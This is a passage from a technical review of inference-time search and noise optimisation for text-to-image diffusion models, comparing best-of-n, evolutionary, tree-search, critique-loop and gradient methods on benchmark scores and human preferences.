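Random search can try any starting noise, while the other two methods stay close to noises they have already tried. Ma and colleagues introduced this restriction to counter what they call "verifier hacking", in which the search quickly fits the scorer's biases and results on other measures get worse. They had seen this in their first random search experiments, which used a small model that generates images of the object categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

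### Results on general prompts

For text-to-image generation, Ma and colleagues ran all three algorithms with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Each search had 2,880 function evaluations, enough for 96 candidates or 48 rounds of zero-order search with two neighbours.

They selected images using the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward or an ensemble of the three. Because the three scores have very different scales, the ensemble ranks the candidates by each score and selects the one with the best average rank. In the bicycle example, suppose the picture with the glowing frame ranks first for aesthetics, third for CLIPScore and second for ImageReward, an average of 2. If the more natural picture ranks second, first and first, its average is 1.33 and it is selected. Ranking ignores how far apart the scores are, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one.

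As an independent check, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, graded the results from 0 to 100 on five qualities. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for random search, and the last three give the average grade under each algorithm.

| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade, random search | Grade, zero-order | Grade, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
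| no selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 | – | – |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Rank ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Selecting images for either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens because the aesthetic predictor often gives high scores to highly stylised pictures that depart from the prompt, while CLIPScore gives more weight to the match with the text than to how the picture looks.

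The table also gives a rough estimate of how strongly the scores correlate across images for the same prompt. Selecting by the aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score by 0.59, while selecting by CLIPScore lowered it by 0.11. If the two scores are linearly related, the ratio of these changes, about −0.2, is their correlation. The reverse comparison also gives −0.2. By the same method, the correlation is about 0.03 between the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for ImageReward and CLIPScore. So the scorers mostly measure different things, even when all the scores rise.

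The rank ensemble got the highest grade, although it gained less on each of the three scores than the scorer dedicated to that score. It achieved 46% of the possible gain in aesthetic score, about 55% in CLIPScore and 72% in ImageReward. The ensemble used these three scores to choose pictures, so only the grade is an independent measure. The grade came from another model, and no people judged the pictures.

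Ma and colleagues break down the grade for the ensemble by category. The average rises from 84.29 to 85.17 with 4 candidates, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64, and shows no sign of levelling off. At 64 candidates, originality has gained 7.8 points, emotional resonance 5.4 and accuracy to the prompt 4.5. Visual quality has gained only 0.6 and internal consistency nothing, but FLUX.1-dev already had grades of 93 and 97 for these two, so there was little left to gain.

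Selection also works on a base model that developers have already fine-tuned on human choices. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL this way raised its average PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and choosing among 32 candidates raised it further, to 23.54. The ensemble that made the choice used PickScore in place of ImageReward, so this larger gain comes partly from measuring the images with a scorer that helped select them.

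Selection can make up for a smaller base model. The much smaller PixArt-Σ with selection matched FLUX.1-dev on CLIPScore and ImageReward and exceeded it on the aesthetic score and the grade, using about a tenth of the computation that FLUX needs for one picture. The grade is weak evidence, however, because PixArt-Σ's grade was slightly higher than FLUX's even without selection, while its ImageReward score was clearly lower.

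### Why random search did better than local search

Random search reached the highest value of the score used for selection in every case. With ImageReward as the scorer, it raised the average from 0.97 to 1.58, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the other two methods searching locally. All the measures on DrawBench judge one picture at a time, and random search can take a high-scoring picture wherever it finds one. The local methods use their search budget to improve candidates that may have been poor to begin with.

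This explanation fits the scores used for selection, but it weakens the case for local search as a defence against the scorer's biases. If small steps protected quality from those biases, the local methods' lower scores should have come with better grades, but their grades were also lower for all four ways of selecting. The local methods did preserve variety across pictures in the ImageNet experiments, but the DrawBench test couldn't measure this because the team made only one picture per prompt.

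### Results on exact descriptions

T2I-CompBench tests whether pictures show the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects that the prompt asks for. Ma and colleagues generated two pictures for each of 1,800 prompts from the benchmark, using random search with 1,920 evaluations, or 64 candidates.

| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
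| no selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Rank ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

Selecting for aesthetics reduced accuracy in every category except position. Texture accuracy fell most, by 7%, so a user who asks for a wooden vase is less likely to get wood from the top-scoring of 64 images than from a single image. The scorer ignores the prompt and may give a glazed vase a higher score.

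ImageReward ranks first in all six categories and the ensemble second, the reverse of their order on DrawBench. The ensemble gives a third of its weight to the aesthetic predictor, which hurts it on a benchmark that measures only accuracy. Part of ImageReward's lead may also come from sharing mistakes with the benchmark, since it is built on BLIP and the benchmark uses another BLIP model to check colour, shape and texture. But ImageReward also leads on position and number, which the benchmark checks with an unrelated object detector.

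A developer therefore needs to decide what the pictures are for before choosing a scorer. Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call for scorers designed for particular tasks.

### Normal pictures, but less variety

Ma and colleagues argue that selection is safer than fine-tuning because it does not change what the base model has learned. Fine-tuning against the aesthetic predictor or CLIPScore for too long can make the model produce only one type of high-scoring picture. They say a selected picture stays within the distribution the model has learned. They also note that selecting by one of these two scores lowered the other by only about 2%, and that the grade still rose.

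Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of any picture by at most n, so a defect that the base model produces once in 10,000 pictures can appear in no more than about 1% of the winners of best-of-96. A more common defect can become widespread. Suppose the base model oversaturates one picture in 100 and the scorer always ranks such a picture first. Best-of-4 then returns an oversaturated picture 4% of the time and best-of-96 returns one 62% of the time, although the base model could have produced each of these pictures on its own. The limit of n also depends on the starting noises being drawn independently. Zero-order search builds each round on the last, so after 48 rounds it may have reached a noise that random drawing would seldom find.

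Search can also make the set of pictures less varied, even when each picture looks normal. Ma and colleagues searched on ImageNet with image classifiers as scorers. As the search grew, precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) rose, but recall (the share of the range of real pictures that the generated ones cover) fell. They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones and is better when lower. Past a certain number of candidates, FID began to get worse even though the classifier-based score was still improving.

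Selection reduces variety because the scorer judges each picture alone. If it slightly prefers dogs seen from the front, nearly every winner will show a dog from the front, and the lost variety can't be detected from any single score. Zero-order search reduced the problem because each search stays near its own random starting point, but the loss of variety returned with a large step size λ. Ma and colleagues suggest scorers that judge the selected set as a whole. They demonstrated that this can work by selecting pictures directly for their effect on FID, which is possible only when the final measure is known in advance.

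Lost variety may not matter to someone who wants one good picture, but it matters more to a designer who asks for four alternatives or a team that generates training data.

### Infrared pictures

Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, aimed to generate infrared images for use as training data. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 infrared street scenes, but many of its pictures still looked like ordinary greyscale photographs. They then retrained CLIP to tell infrared images from greyscale ones. Their score takes half the picture's similarity to the caption "An INFRARED photo of" the scene and subtracts half its similarity to the same caption with "GRAYSCALE" in place of "INFRARED", which directly penalises the base model's most common mistake. In their example, an unmodified CLIP gave the less realistic of two generated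 pictures the higher score.

With 336 evaluations, enough for 12 candidates at 28 steps, random search lowered FID from 74.58 to 66.74 and zero-order search lowered it to 69.15. FID reflects variety as well as realism, so choosing among 12 candidates evidently did not reduce variety enough to cancel the gain in realism. The result is also consistent with Ma and colleagues' claim that random search makes better use of a small budget.

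### Best-of-8 for posters

Posters are a harder test, because a good one needs correct lettering and a clear layout as well as an attractive image. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a poster scorer on 70,000 pairs judged by three large AI models, and tested it on pairs on which at least three of four professional annotators agreed.

General scorers chose the better of two posters from recent generators less often than a coin toss would. HPSv3 was right in 41.2% of pairs, PickScore in 44.1% and ImageReward in 49.3%, while PosterReward was right in 86.0%. If these pairs are typical, selecting with HPSv3 makes the average poster worse, and adding candidates makes it worse still. HPSv3's usefulness for posters depends heavily on the base model, though, since it was right 72.9% of the time on posters from older generators, where quality varied more.

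Lai and colleagues also had 13 generators make eight posters for each of 250 prompts and recorded the average score and the average best-of-8 score. Five of the generators show the range:

| Generator | Average score | Spread within a prompt (standard deviation) | Average best-of-8 score | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana-Pro | 13.36 | 1.91 | 15.77 | 1.26 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 11.86 | 1.46 | 13.85 | 1.36 |
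| Qwen-Image | 7.69 | 2.55 | 11.06 | 1.32 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.55 | 3.85 | 7.81 | 1.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | −2.90 | 2.68 | 1.24 | 1.54 |

Across all 13 generators, the gain is between 1.2 and 1.5 standard deviations, close to the 1.42 expected for the best of eight draws from a normal distribution. Generators whose scores vary more therefore gain more points. FLUX.1-dev gains 5.3, while the steadier Qwen-Image-2512 gains only 2.0. The best of eight posters from FLUX.1-dev still scores about the same as an average single poster from Qwen-Image, and well below one from Qwen-Image-2512. For posters, switching to a better base model raises the score more than picking the best of eight does. PosterReward both chose the winners and produced all these scores, so they do not measure how much better the selected posters would look to people.

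The supplement to *PosterReward* compares the choices of several judges on sets of eight posters. PosterReward was more sensitive to spelling and layout than HPSv3. UnifiedReward, which writes its rating as text, often gave several posters the same score and so could not pick a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given all eight posters at once, tended to choose the first one if it was good enough, and its written reasoning mostly justified that choice. The comparison consists of six sets of examples selected by the developers and does not report how often each judge was right.

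Lai and colleagues measured the effect of order on pairs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 28.8% of the time when it was "no". When they built their own training data, they showed each pair to the AI judges twice, reversing the order the second time.

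## Refining a picture in rounds without gradients

In best-of-n selection, earlier scores don't affect later draws, so the hundredth candidate is no more likely to be good than the first. Refinement uses the results of each round to decide what to try in the next. The methods below need only scores or written comments, so they also work with scorers that can't supply gradients, such as commercial models that return text.

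| Method | Kept between rounds | Changed in each round | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | the best noises so far and a distribution fitted to them | the coarse pattern of the starting noise | the picture budget runs out |
| Chained selection | the highest-scoring picture | noise added to that picture | a fixed number of rounds is over |
| Depth-first tree search | one half-denoised picture | noise added back when its score is too low | the picture is finished |
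| Critique and revision | the request, and often the picture | the wording of the request or part of the picture | the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out |

### Evolutionary search over coarse noise

Zero-order search tries small changes to the noise in every direction, but most directions barely affect the picture. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) added disturbances of equal size to the starting noise of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Broad, smooth disturbances (low spatial frequencies) rearranged the picture, while fine-grained ones hardly changed it.

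Their explanation is that broad shapes carry more of a picture's energy than fine detail, so they emerge from the noise earlier. Until a pattern emerges, the sampler shrinks any disturbance to it along with the rest of the noise. Afterwards the sampler treats the disturbance as part of the picture and amplifies it. In the flow formula, where the noise has weight σ and the picture 1 − σ, a disturbance to a pattern that emerges at σ* first shrinks by a factor of σ* and then grows by 1 / (1 − σ*). The pattern emerges when picture and noise are equally strong at its frequency f, that is, when (1 − σ*) · √P(f) = σ*, where P(f) is the picture's energy at that frequency. The total effect is therefore

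σ* / (1 − σ*) = √P(f).

Ye and colleagues found that P(f) falls roughly as f to the power −1.29 in SDXL's latents, so doubling the frequency should reduce the effect to 64% of its previous size. The derivation treats the network as linear and each frequency as independent, but the effect they measured in eight frequency bands over 100 prompts still fell steadily and closely followed a power law.

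Their method searches only the coarse pattern:

1. Draw a starting noise and apply a wavelet transform, a reversible calculation that separates coarse patterns from fine detail. Each of four levels halves the height and width of the coarse part, so a latent of 16,384 numbers has a coarse part of 64. Freeze the rest.
2. Draw a batch of new coarse parts, at first from the standard normal distribution, as for ordinary noise.
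3. Combine each one with the frozen detail, make the finished picture and score it.
4. Keep the top-scoring candidates from all rounds so far, and move the mean and variance of each coarse number part of the way towards theirs.
5. Draw the next batch from the updated distribution and repeat until the budget runs out. One more draw gives the final picture.

Suppose the three best candidates have the values 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 for one of the coarse numbers. Their mean is 0.9 and their variance is 0.06. If the distribution moves halfway toward that mean and variance, its mean goes from 0 to 0.45 and its variance from 1 to 0.53, so the next batch will mostly have positive values for that number.

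The length of the noise vector usually stays close to its normal value of 128 because the other 16,320 numbers are frozen. This is a weak safeguard, since the 64 numbers that change have the most influence on the picture and can drift to unusual values without changing the length much.

### Small gains at 200 pictures, larger ones at 1,000

Ye and colleagues compared their search with best-of-n at 200 scored pictures per prompt. In each row below, the same scorer guided the search and measured the result.

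| Scorer | SDXL, one picture | SDXL, best-of-200 | SDXL, evolutionary | FLUX, one picture | FLUX, best-of-200 | FLUX, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 32.07 | 43.30 | 43.53 | 33.26 | 39.50 | 40.18 |
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 | 22.00 | 23.17 | 23.35 |
| HPSv2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 | 28.08 | 30.10 | 30.68 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
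| Aesthetic predictor | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.19 | 6.80 | 7.03 |

Evolutionary search wins all ten comparisons, but best-of-200 already achieves most of the gain. Evolutionary search adds between 2% and 18% to the gain from best-of-200 on SDXL, and between 11% and 38% on FLUX.1-dev. The smallest difference, in CLIP similarity on SDXL, is within the variation between repeated runs. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the PickScore differences predicts that people would prefer the evolved picture to the best of 200 about 55% of the time. Because this prediction comes from PickScore, a search that exploits PickScore's errors would raise it too.

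Zero-order search and search over paths both scored lower than best-of-200 in all ten cases, which agrees with the results of Ma and colleagues. Using earlier scores therefore doesn't help by itself.

The advantage of evolutionary search over best-of-n grows with the budget. With the aesthetic predictor on SDXL, best-of-n levelled off after about 200 pictures, while evolutionary search was still improving at 1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 200 to 1,000 independent draws raises the expected maximum by only half a standard deviation. Evolutionary search can go further because it changes the distribution it draws from. This also removes the limit that best-of-n places on how common a rare defect can become.

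An ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, shows where the gain comes from. All versions used SDXL, the aesthetic predictor and 200 pictures:

| What the search changes | How it searches | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part (four levels) | evolutionary | 6.49 |
| Coarse part (four levels) | random | 6.28 |
| All frequencies | evolutionary | 5.96 |
| Fine detail only | evolutionary | 5.84 |
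| Random directions, as many as in the coarse part | evolutionary | 5.66 |

Evolutionary search over all frequencies did worse than best-of-200 in the main comparison (6.35), probably because 200 pictures are far too few to estimate a mean and variance for every number in the latent. Reducing the number of directions isn't enough, though, since random directions gave the lowest score. The size of the coarse part matters less, with two levels of wavelets scoring 6.38 and six levels scoring 6.29.

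Evolutionary search can take longer than best-of-n for the same number of pictures, because each round has to wait for the previous one, while the draws in best-of-n don't depend on each other. Ye and colleagues reduce the time with quick previews, which take 4 steps with a fast version of SDXL or 10 steps with a flow model, instead of the usual 50. The search uses only the order of the scores, so previews can be rough as long as their scores put the candidates in the same order as the finished pictures' scores. On SDXL, previews cut the running time by about 85%, and evolutionary search still scored higher than the other methods when all of them used previews.

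### Chained selection

*HPSv3* describes a loop called Chain-of-Human-Preference, which begins by choosing a generator. FLUX Dev, Kolors, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 each make four pictures for the prompt, and the generator whose pictures have the highest average HPSv3 score advances to the next stage. The choice can matter a great deal, because Stable Diffusion 3 averages 5.31 on HPSv3's benchmark while the other three average between 10.27 and 10.55.

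The chosen generator then makes a batch of pictures. The system takes the highest-scoring one, mixes it with noise, and has the generator denoise the mixture under the original prompt to produce the next batch. The noise strength is 0.8 in the first two rounds, which keeps little more than the picture's broad layout and colours, and 0.5 afterwards. After four rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring picture across all rounds.

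On 1,000 prompts, the average score in the first stage rose from 11.34 with one round to 11.69 with four. In the second stage, the averages over five rounds were 11.59, 12.69, 12.64, 12.84 and 12.82, with almost nine-tenths of the gain coming in the second round. Some of the overall gain must come from ordinary selection, because each round adds more pictures to choose from. Separating this effect from the benefit of starting with a good picture would require a best-of-n test with the same number of pictures.

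Starting each round from the previous winner also carries over its faults. In the bicycle example, the picture with the glowing red frame would win the first round, and every picture in the next batch would begin with some of its colours.

*HPSv3* compared scorers in a human study. On 100 pairs, people preferred the loop's results with HPSv3 to those with ImageReward 87% of the time, and they also clearly preferred them to the results with HPSv2 and PickScore. This is strong evidence that the scorer matters, but each scorer chose the generator as well as the picture, so some of ImageReward's losses may come from choosing a weaker generator at the start. The developers also noticed that results were unstable with ImageReward and HPSv2, and that with PickScore the pictures no longer fitted the prompt.

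### Tree search over denoising paths

Chain-of-Human-Preference adds noise to finished pictures, but a system can also backtrack before denoising is complete. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a tree in which each half-finished picture can branch into several continuations.

Their breadth-first search develops K half-finished pictures side by side. At chosen noise levels it scores the clean estimate of each one and gives picture k

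round( K · fₖ^τ / Σ f^τ )

continuations, where fₖ is its score and a larger τ favours the leaders more strongly. With four pictures that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and τ = 1, the first gets two continuations, the next two get one each, and the last gets none. The formula needs positive scores, so ImageReward's scores, which are often negative, would need converting first. It also needs a stochastic sampler, so that the two continuations of the first picture differ. For deterministic samplers, Zhang and colleagues allow at most one continuation per picture, so the search starts with many pictures and gradually drops the weak ones.

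Depth-first search follows a single picture. If the score of its estimated clean image falls below a threshold set for that noise level, the system adds noise to return to an earlier level and tries again, up to a maximum number of times. Hard prompts therefore automatically get more computation than easy ones, which finish quickly. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on 300 prompts about colour, sorted into four levels of difficulty.

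On five sets of 300 prompts from T2I-CompBench, depth-first search did better than best-of-n with up to half the computation. However, the search used the benchmark's own checkers as its scorers, so the test shows efficient search for a known target. The result may not carry over to preference scorers, whose scores are not reliably comparable across prompts. For example, if a scorer gives low scores to all design prompts, the search will keep backtracking from good designs.

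### Revising the prompt after a critique

A scorer built on a vision-language model can describe a picture's faults in words, which gives the system information about what to change that a single score doesn't provide. *RationalRewards* uses its scorer this way in a loop called Generate–Critique–Refine. The scorer rates a picture from 1 to 4 on following the text, on physical and visual quality, and on any lettering. When the task is to edit an existing picture, it also rates how well the result preserves the original. It explains each rating and writes a more specific request. If any rating is below 3.0, the generator makes a new picture from that request. The loop allows one revision and doesn't check whether the second picture is better than the first.

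The critique takes about 0.4 seconds, but a revision also requires making a second picture, so the fair comparison would be with best-of-2. *RationalRewards* instead compares the loop with fine-tuning that uses the same scorer, and with a tool that rewrites the request before the generator makes a picture. The scores below come from PICA-Bench, which tests whether an edit correctly renders physical effects such as shadows and reflections.

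| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 41.07 | 49.71 |
| Request rewritten in advance | 45.28 | 50.97 |
| Request revised after critique | 48.12 | 55.65 |
| Fine-tuned with the same scorer | 44.25 | 54.11 |

Rewriting the request in advance accounts for 60% of the loop's gain with FLUX.1 Kontext but only 21% with Qwen-Image-Edit. A more detailed request therefore helps even when nobody has looked at a picture, and the critique adds a further 2.8 to 4.7 points. However, edits that involve refraction got worse with both generators.

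On ImgEdit-Bench, a more general editing test, FLUX.1 Kontext scores 3.52 on its own, 3.84 after fine-tuning and 4.01 with the critique loop. In the text of *RationalRewards*, 4.01 is the score for the fine-tuned model with the loop, but the table presents the loop as an alternative to fine-tuning. If the text is right, the loop added 0.17 points, about a third of the total gain. The developers did not have people judge the revised pictures.

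### Editing the picture in several rounds

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer loop and compares it directly with best-of-n. After each picture, a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the picture meets the prompt. A critic receives the answers, the picture, the earlier instructions and the number of steps left, then chooses one of four actions: continue editing, edit the previous picture instead, start again, or stop. A separate image-editing model makes the edits.

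For a prompt about a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest, the first picture showed a flamingo grazing in a field. The editor moved the bird to a rainforest on the critic's instruction. The next instruction, to make the bird more "animated", produced a cartoon. The critic then went back to the rainforest picture, and an instruction to give the bird spread wings and a dancing pose worked.

The main test was ConceptMix, whose prompts combine a set number of requirements. A picture counts as correct only if it meets all of them. Jaiswal and colleagues split a fixed number of generating and editing calls between separate pictures and successive rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures from Qwen-Image on a sample of the harder prompts. A single call gave 32.3%.

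| Total calls | All on separate pictures (best-of-n) | Two pictures, the rest on rounds | All on rounds for one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Refining one picture over four calls did better than best-of-8, and eight calls did better than best-of-16. If every prompt had a 32.3% chance of success on each try, at least one of 16 tries would be correct 99.8% of the time. Best-of-16 reached only 52.1%, so either the generator fails on some prompts almost every time or the model that checks the pictures often fails to identify a correct one. Editing helps when the generator keeps failing on a prompt, because it can fix one requirement at a time.

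The advantage is smaller where the generator is already good. On T2I-CompBench, running the loop with one picture raised Qwen-Image's score for three-dimensional positions from 63.1 to 77.3 but slightly lowered its scores for colour and texture, which were already above 92. On TIIF-Bench, a test of following instructions, the loop raised the overall score from 85.2 to only 85.4 with one picture, and to 87.4 with two pictures side by side.

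Going back and starting again contributed little. The loop solved 69.7% of a sample of prompts with both actions and 67.3% with neither. The choice of critic made a larger difference, with the loop solving 66.3% using the open model Qwen3-VL-32B and 74.0% using Gemini Pro.

Comparing the methods by number of calls somewhat favours the loop, because the count leaves out the critic's work and the loop has a trained editor that best-of-n lacks. *UniT* (2026) avoids separate models by fine-tuning one model on about 12,000 multi-round examples to generate, check and revise its own pictures. The fine-tuning took 700 hours of computation on H100 processors, and it loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

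Jaiswal and colleagues graded the ConceptMix pictures with a stronger model than the one in the loop, but both were versions of Gemini and may make the same mistakes. They therefore also had three people judge each of 150 pairs of pictures. The judges preferred the loop's picture to the best-of-16 picture 58.7% of the time. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points, so the preference is probably real but modest. In another test, the system had to remove objects from a scene one by one, and people checked every step. The loop completed 43 of 56 scenes, compared with 36 for choosing the best of four candidates at each step.

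The loop can correct only the faults that its models detect and the editor can fix. For a prompt for a heart-shaped giraffe, the checking model accepted a normally shaped one. In another case, the checks were right, but the editor could not put a carrot in front of a pine tree.

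## Following the scorer's gradient back to the noise

Every search described so far tries changes to the noise and keeps the ones that score well. But most preference scorers are neural networks, as are the decoder and the base model, so a system can calculate how the score would change if any one number in the starting noise rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The system calculates them by backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, but it adjusts the noise and leaves the networks' weights fixed.

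One backward pass gives the rate at which the score changes with each of the 16,384 numbers in a small latent. Estimating this gradient from scores alone is much harder. In *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, Chang and Ye (2026) explain that an accurate estimate needs more trial images as the number of dimensions grows.

### One step up the gradient

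Let G(ε, c) be the picture that the base model and decoder make from noise ε and prompt c. The basic update is

ε(new) = ε + η · ∇ r(G(ε, c), c),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. ReNO, the best-known method of this kind, adds up several scorers with weights λᵢ and includes a regulariser K, which favours noise of normal length:

ε(new) = ε + η · ∇ [ K(ε) + Σ λᵢ · rᵢ(G(ε, c), c) ].

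For the bicycle prompt, one iteration runs as follows:

1. The base model turns the noise into a latent, and the decoder turns the latent into a picture.
2. The scorers rate the picture, and the system adds up their weighted scores. If the total is the highest so far, it saves the picture.
3. Backpropagation through the scorers shows how each of the picture's 786,432 colour values affects the total.
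4. Backpropagation through the decoder and then the base model converts these rates into one rate for each number in the starting noise.
5. The system shortens the gradient if it is too long, multiplies it by η and adds it to the noise.

Suppose the gradient has length 0.8 and its entry for one noise value is 0.004. ReNO caps the length at 0.1, which reduces the entry to 0.0005. With η = 5, that noise value rises by 0.0025, say from 0.4000 to 0.4025. Together, the changes to all 16,384 noise values move the noise vector by a distance of 0.5, so the total score should rise by about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

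In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove that small enough gradient steps raise the average score if the score varies smoothly with the noise. They also warn that the resulting images can fall outside the base model's distribution.

### From fifty denoising steps to one

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimate in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* that storing them for 50 denoising steps would take nearly a terabyte of memory. Their method, DOODL, uses a sampler that can run exactly backwards, so it can recalculate these results instead of storing them. After each update, it rescales the noise vector to its original length.

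With the aesthetic predictor as its scorer, DOODL won 58% of comparisons with the unoptimised pictures and lost 31%. Against ordinary classifier guidance, which follows a rougher gradient, it won 48% and lost 45%. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to vivid colours and contrast, which classifier guidance can also produce. They add that DOODL was more likely to warp objects.

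DOODL is also slow. Eyring and colleagues measured 24 seconds per update and 20 minutes per picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method, ReNO, uses base models that make a picture in one step, which shortens the backward path and avoids gradients that explode or vanish over many steps. With CLIPScore as its only scorer, ReNO took 10 seconds on SD-Turbo, a one-step relative of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and used a quarter as much memory as DOODL. It raised CLIPScore by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for DOODL.

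The full version of ReNO makes 50 updates with momentum, so each update also repeats 90% of the previous one. It returns the highest-scoring picture from the whole run. One picture takes 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 processor, depending on the base model, and 15 to 50 gigabytes of memory.

The total score is 1.0 × ImageReward + 5.0 × HPSv2 + 0.05 × PickScore + 1.0 × CLIPScore. The weights look odd because the scorers use different scales. If each scorer's usual range is rescaled to 0–1, the weights become 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, so ImageReward has about 60% of the total weight.

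### What each scorer improves and harms

Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with each scorer alone and with all four together. They checked colours, shapes and textures with T2I-CompBench, and appearance with the aesthetic predictor, which they did not use in the optimisation.

| Scorer used | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
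| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| all four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

CLIPScore and ImageReward make the picture match the prompt better but lower its aesthetic score, while HPSv2 and PickScore raise both, with smaller gains in accuracy. ImageReward provides most of the full combination's accuracy, though the benchmark's use of BLIP may again inflate its score. CLIPScore adds almost nothing to the other three, which together score 0.778, 0.630, 0.746 and 5.71 without it.

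### Benchmarks, human judges and variety

ReNO improved every base model on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether images generated from about 550 prompts show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| Base model | Colour | Shape | Texture | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.72 | 0.45 → 0.59 |
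| SD-Turbo | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.44 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.75 | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.61 → 0.78 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.69 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.72 |

Placing objects correctly remained difficult with ReNO. SD-Turbo did so in 7% of GenEval's position prompts without ReNO and 12% with it, while its score for prompts with two objects rose from 51% to 82%. Several very different base models also ended up with similar results. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the scorers limit the results, because they are poor at judging how objects relate to each other.

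Best-of-n selection achieves much of the improvement without gradients. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, compared it with ReNO on GenEval. On SD-Turbo, best-of-n reached 0.60 in 10 seconds and ReNO reached 0.63 in 20. On SANA-Sprint, a newer model that scores 0.70 unaided, best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds and ReNO reached 0.81 in 30. Best-of-n achieved about four-fifths of ReNO's gain in half the time.

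The original ReNO paper tested human preferences on slightly more than 1,000 prompts, with an average of 495 people taking part in each comparison between two systems. They preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it 77% of the time. SD-Turbo with ReNO also won more than 60% of comparisons with SDXL, a larger model running 50 steps, and HyperSDXL with ReNO won 54% against the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. Judges saw a larger improvement in looks than in faithfulness to the prompt. The study did not include best-of-n, so it does not show whether people would prefer an optimised picture to the best of several dozen ordinary ones.

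To measure variety, Eyring and colleagues made pictures from 50 starting noises for each of 110 prompts. With ReNO, the average similarity between pictures for the same prompt, measured by the image network DINO, fell from 0.770 to 0.712 on SD-Turbo and from 0.835 to 0.763 on SDXL-Turbo. One-step models tend to produce similar pictures, and optimisation seems to have made them less alike. A second measure, LPIPS, also fell, which Eyring and colleagues count as more variety. But LPIPS normally measures difference, so a fall would mean the pictures became more alike.

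Chang and Ye found the opposite effect. With 64 pictures per prompt, optimising more strongly for PickScore reduced variety for every method they compared.

### Scores that random drawing would almost never reach

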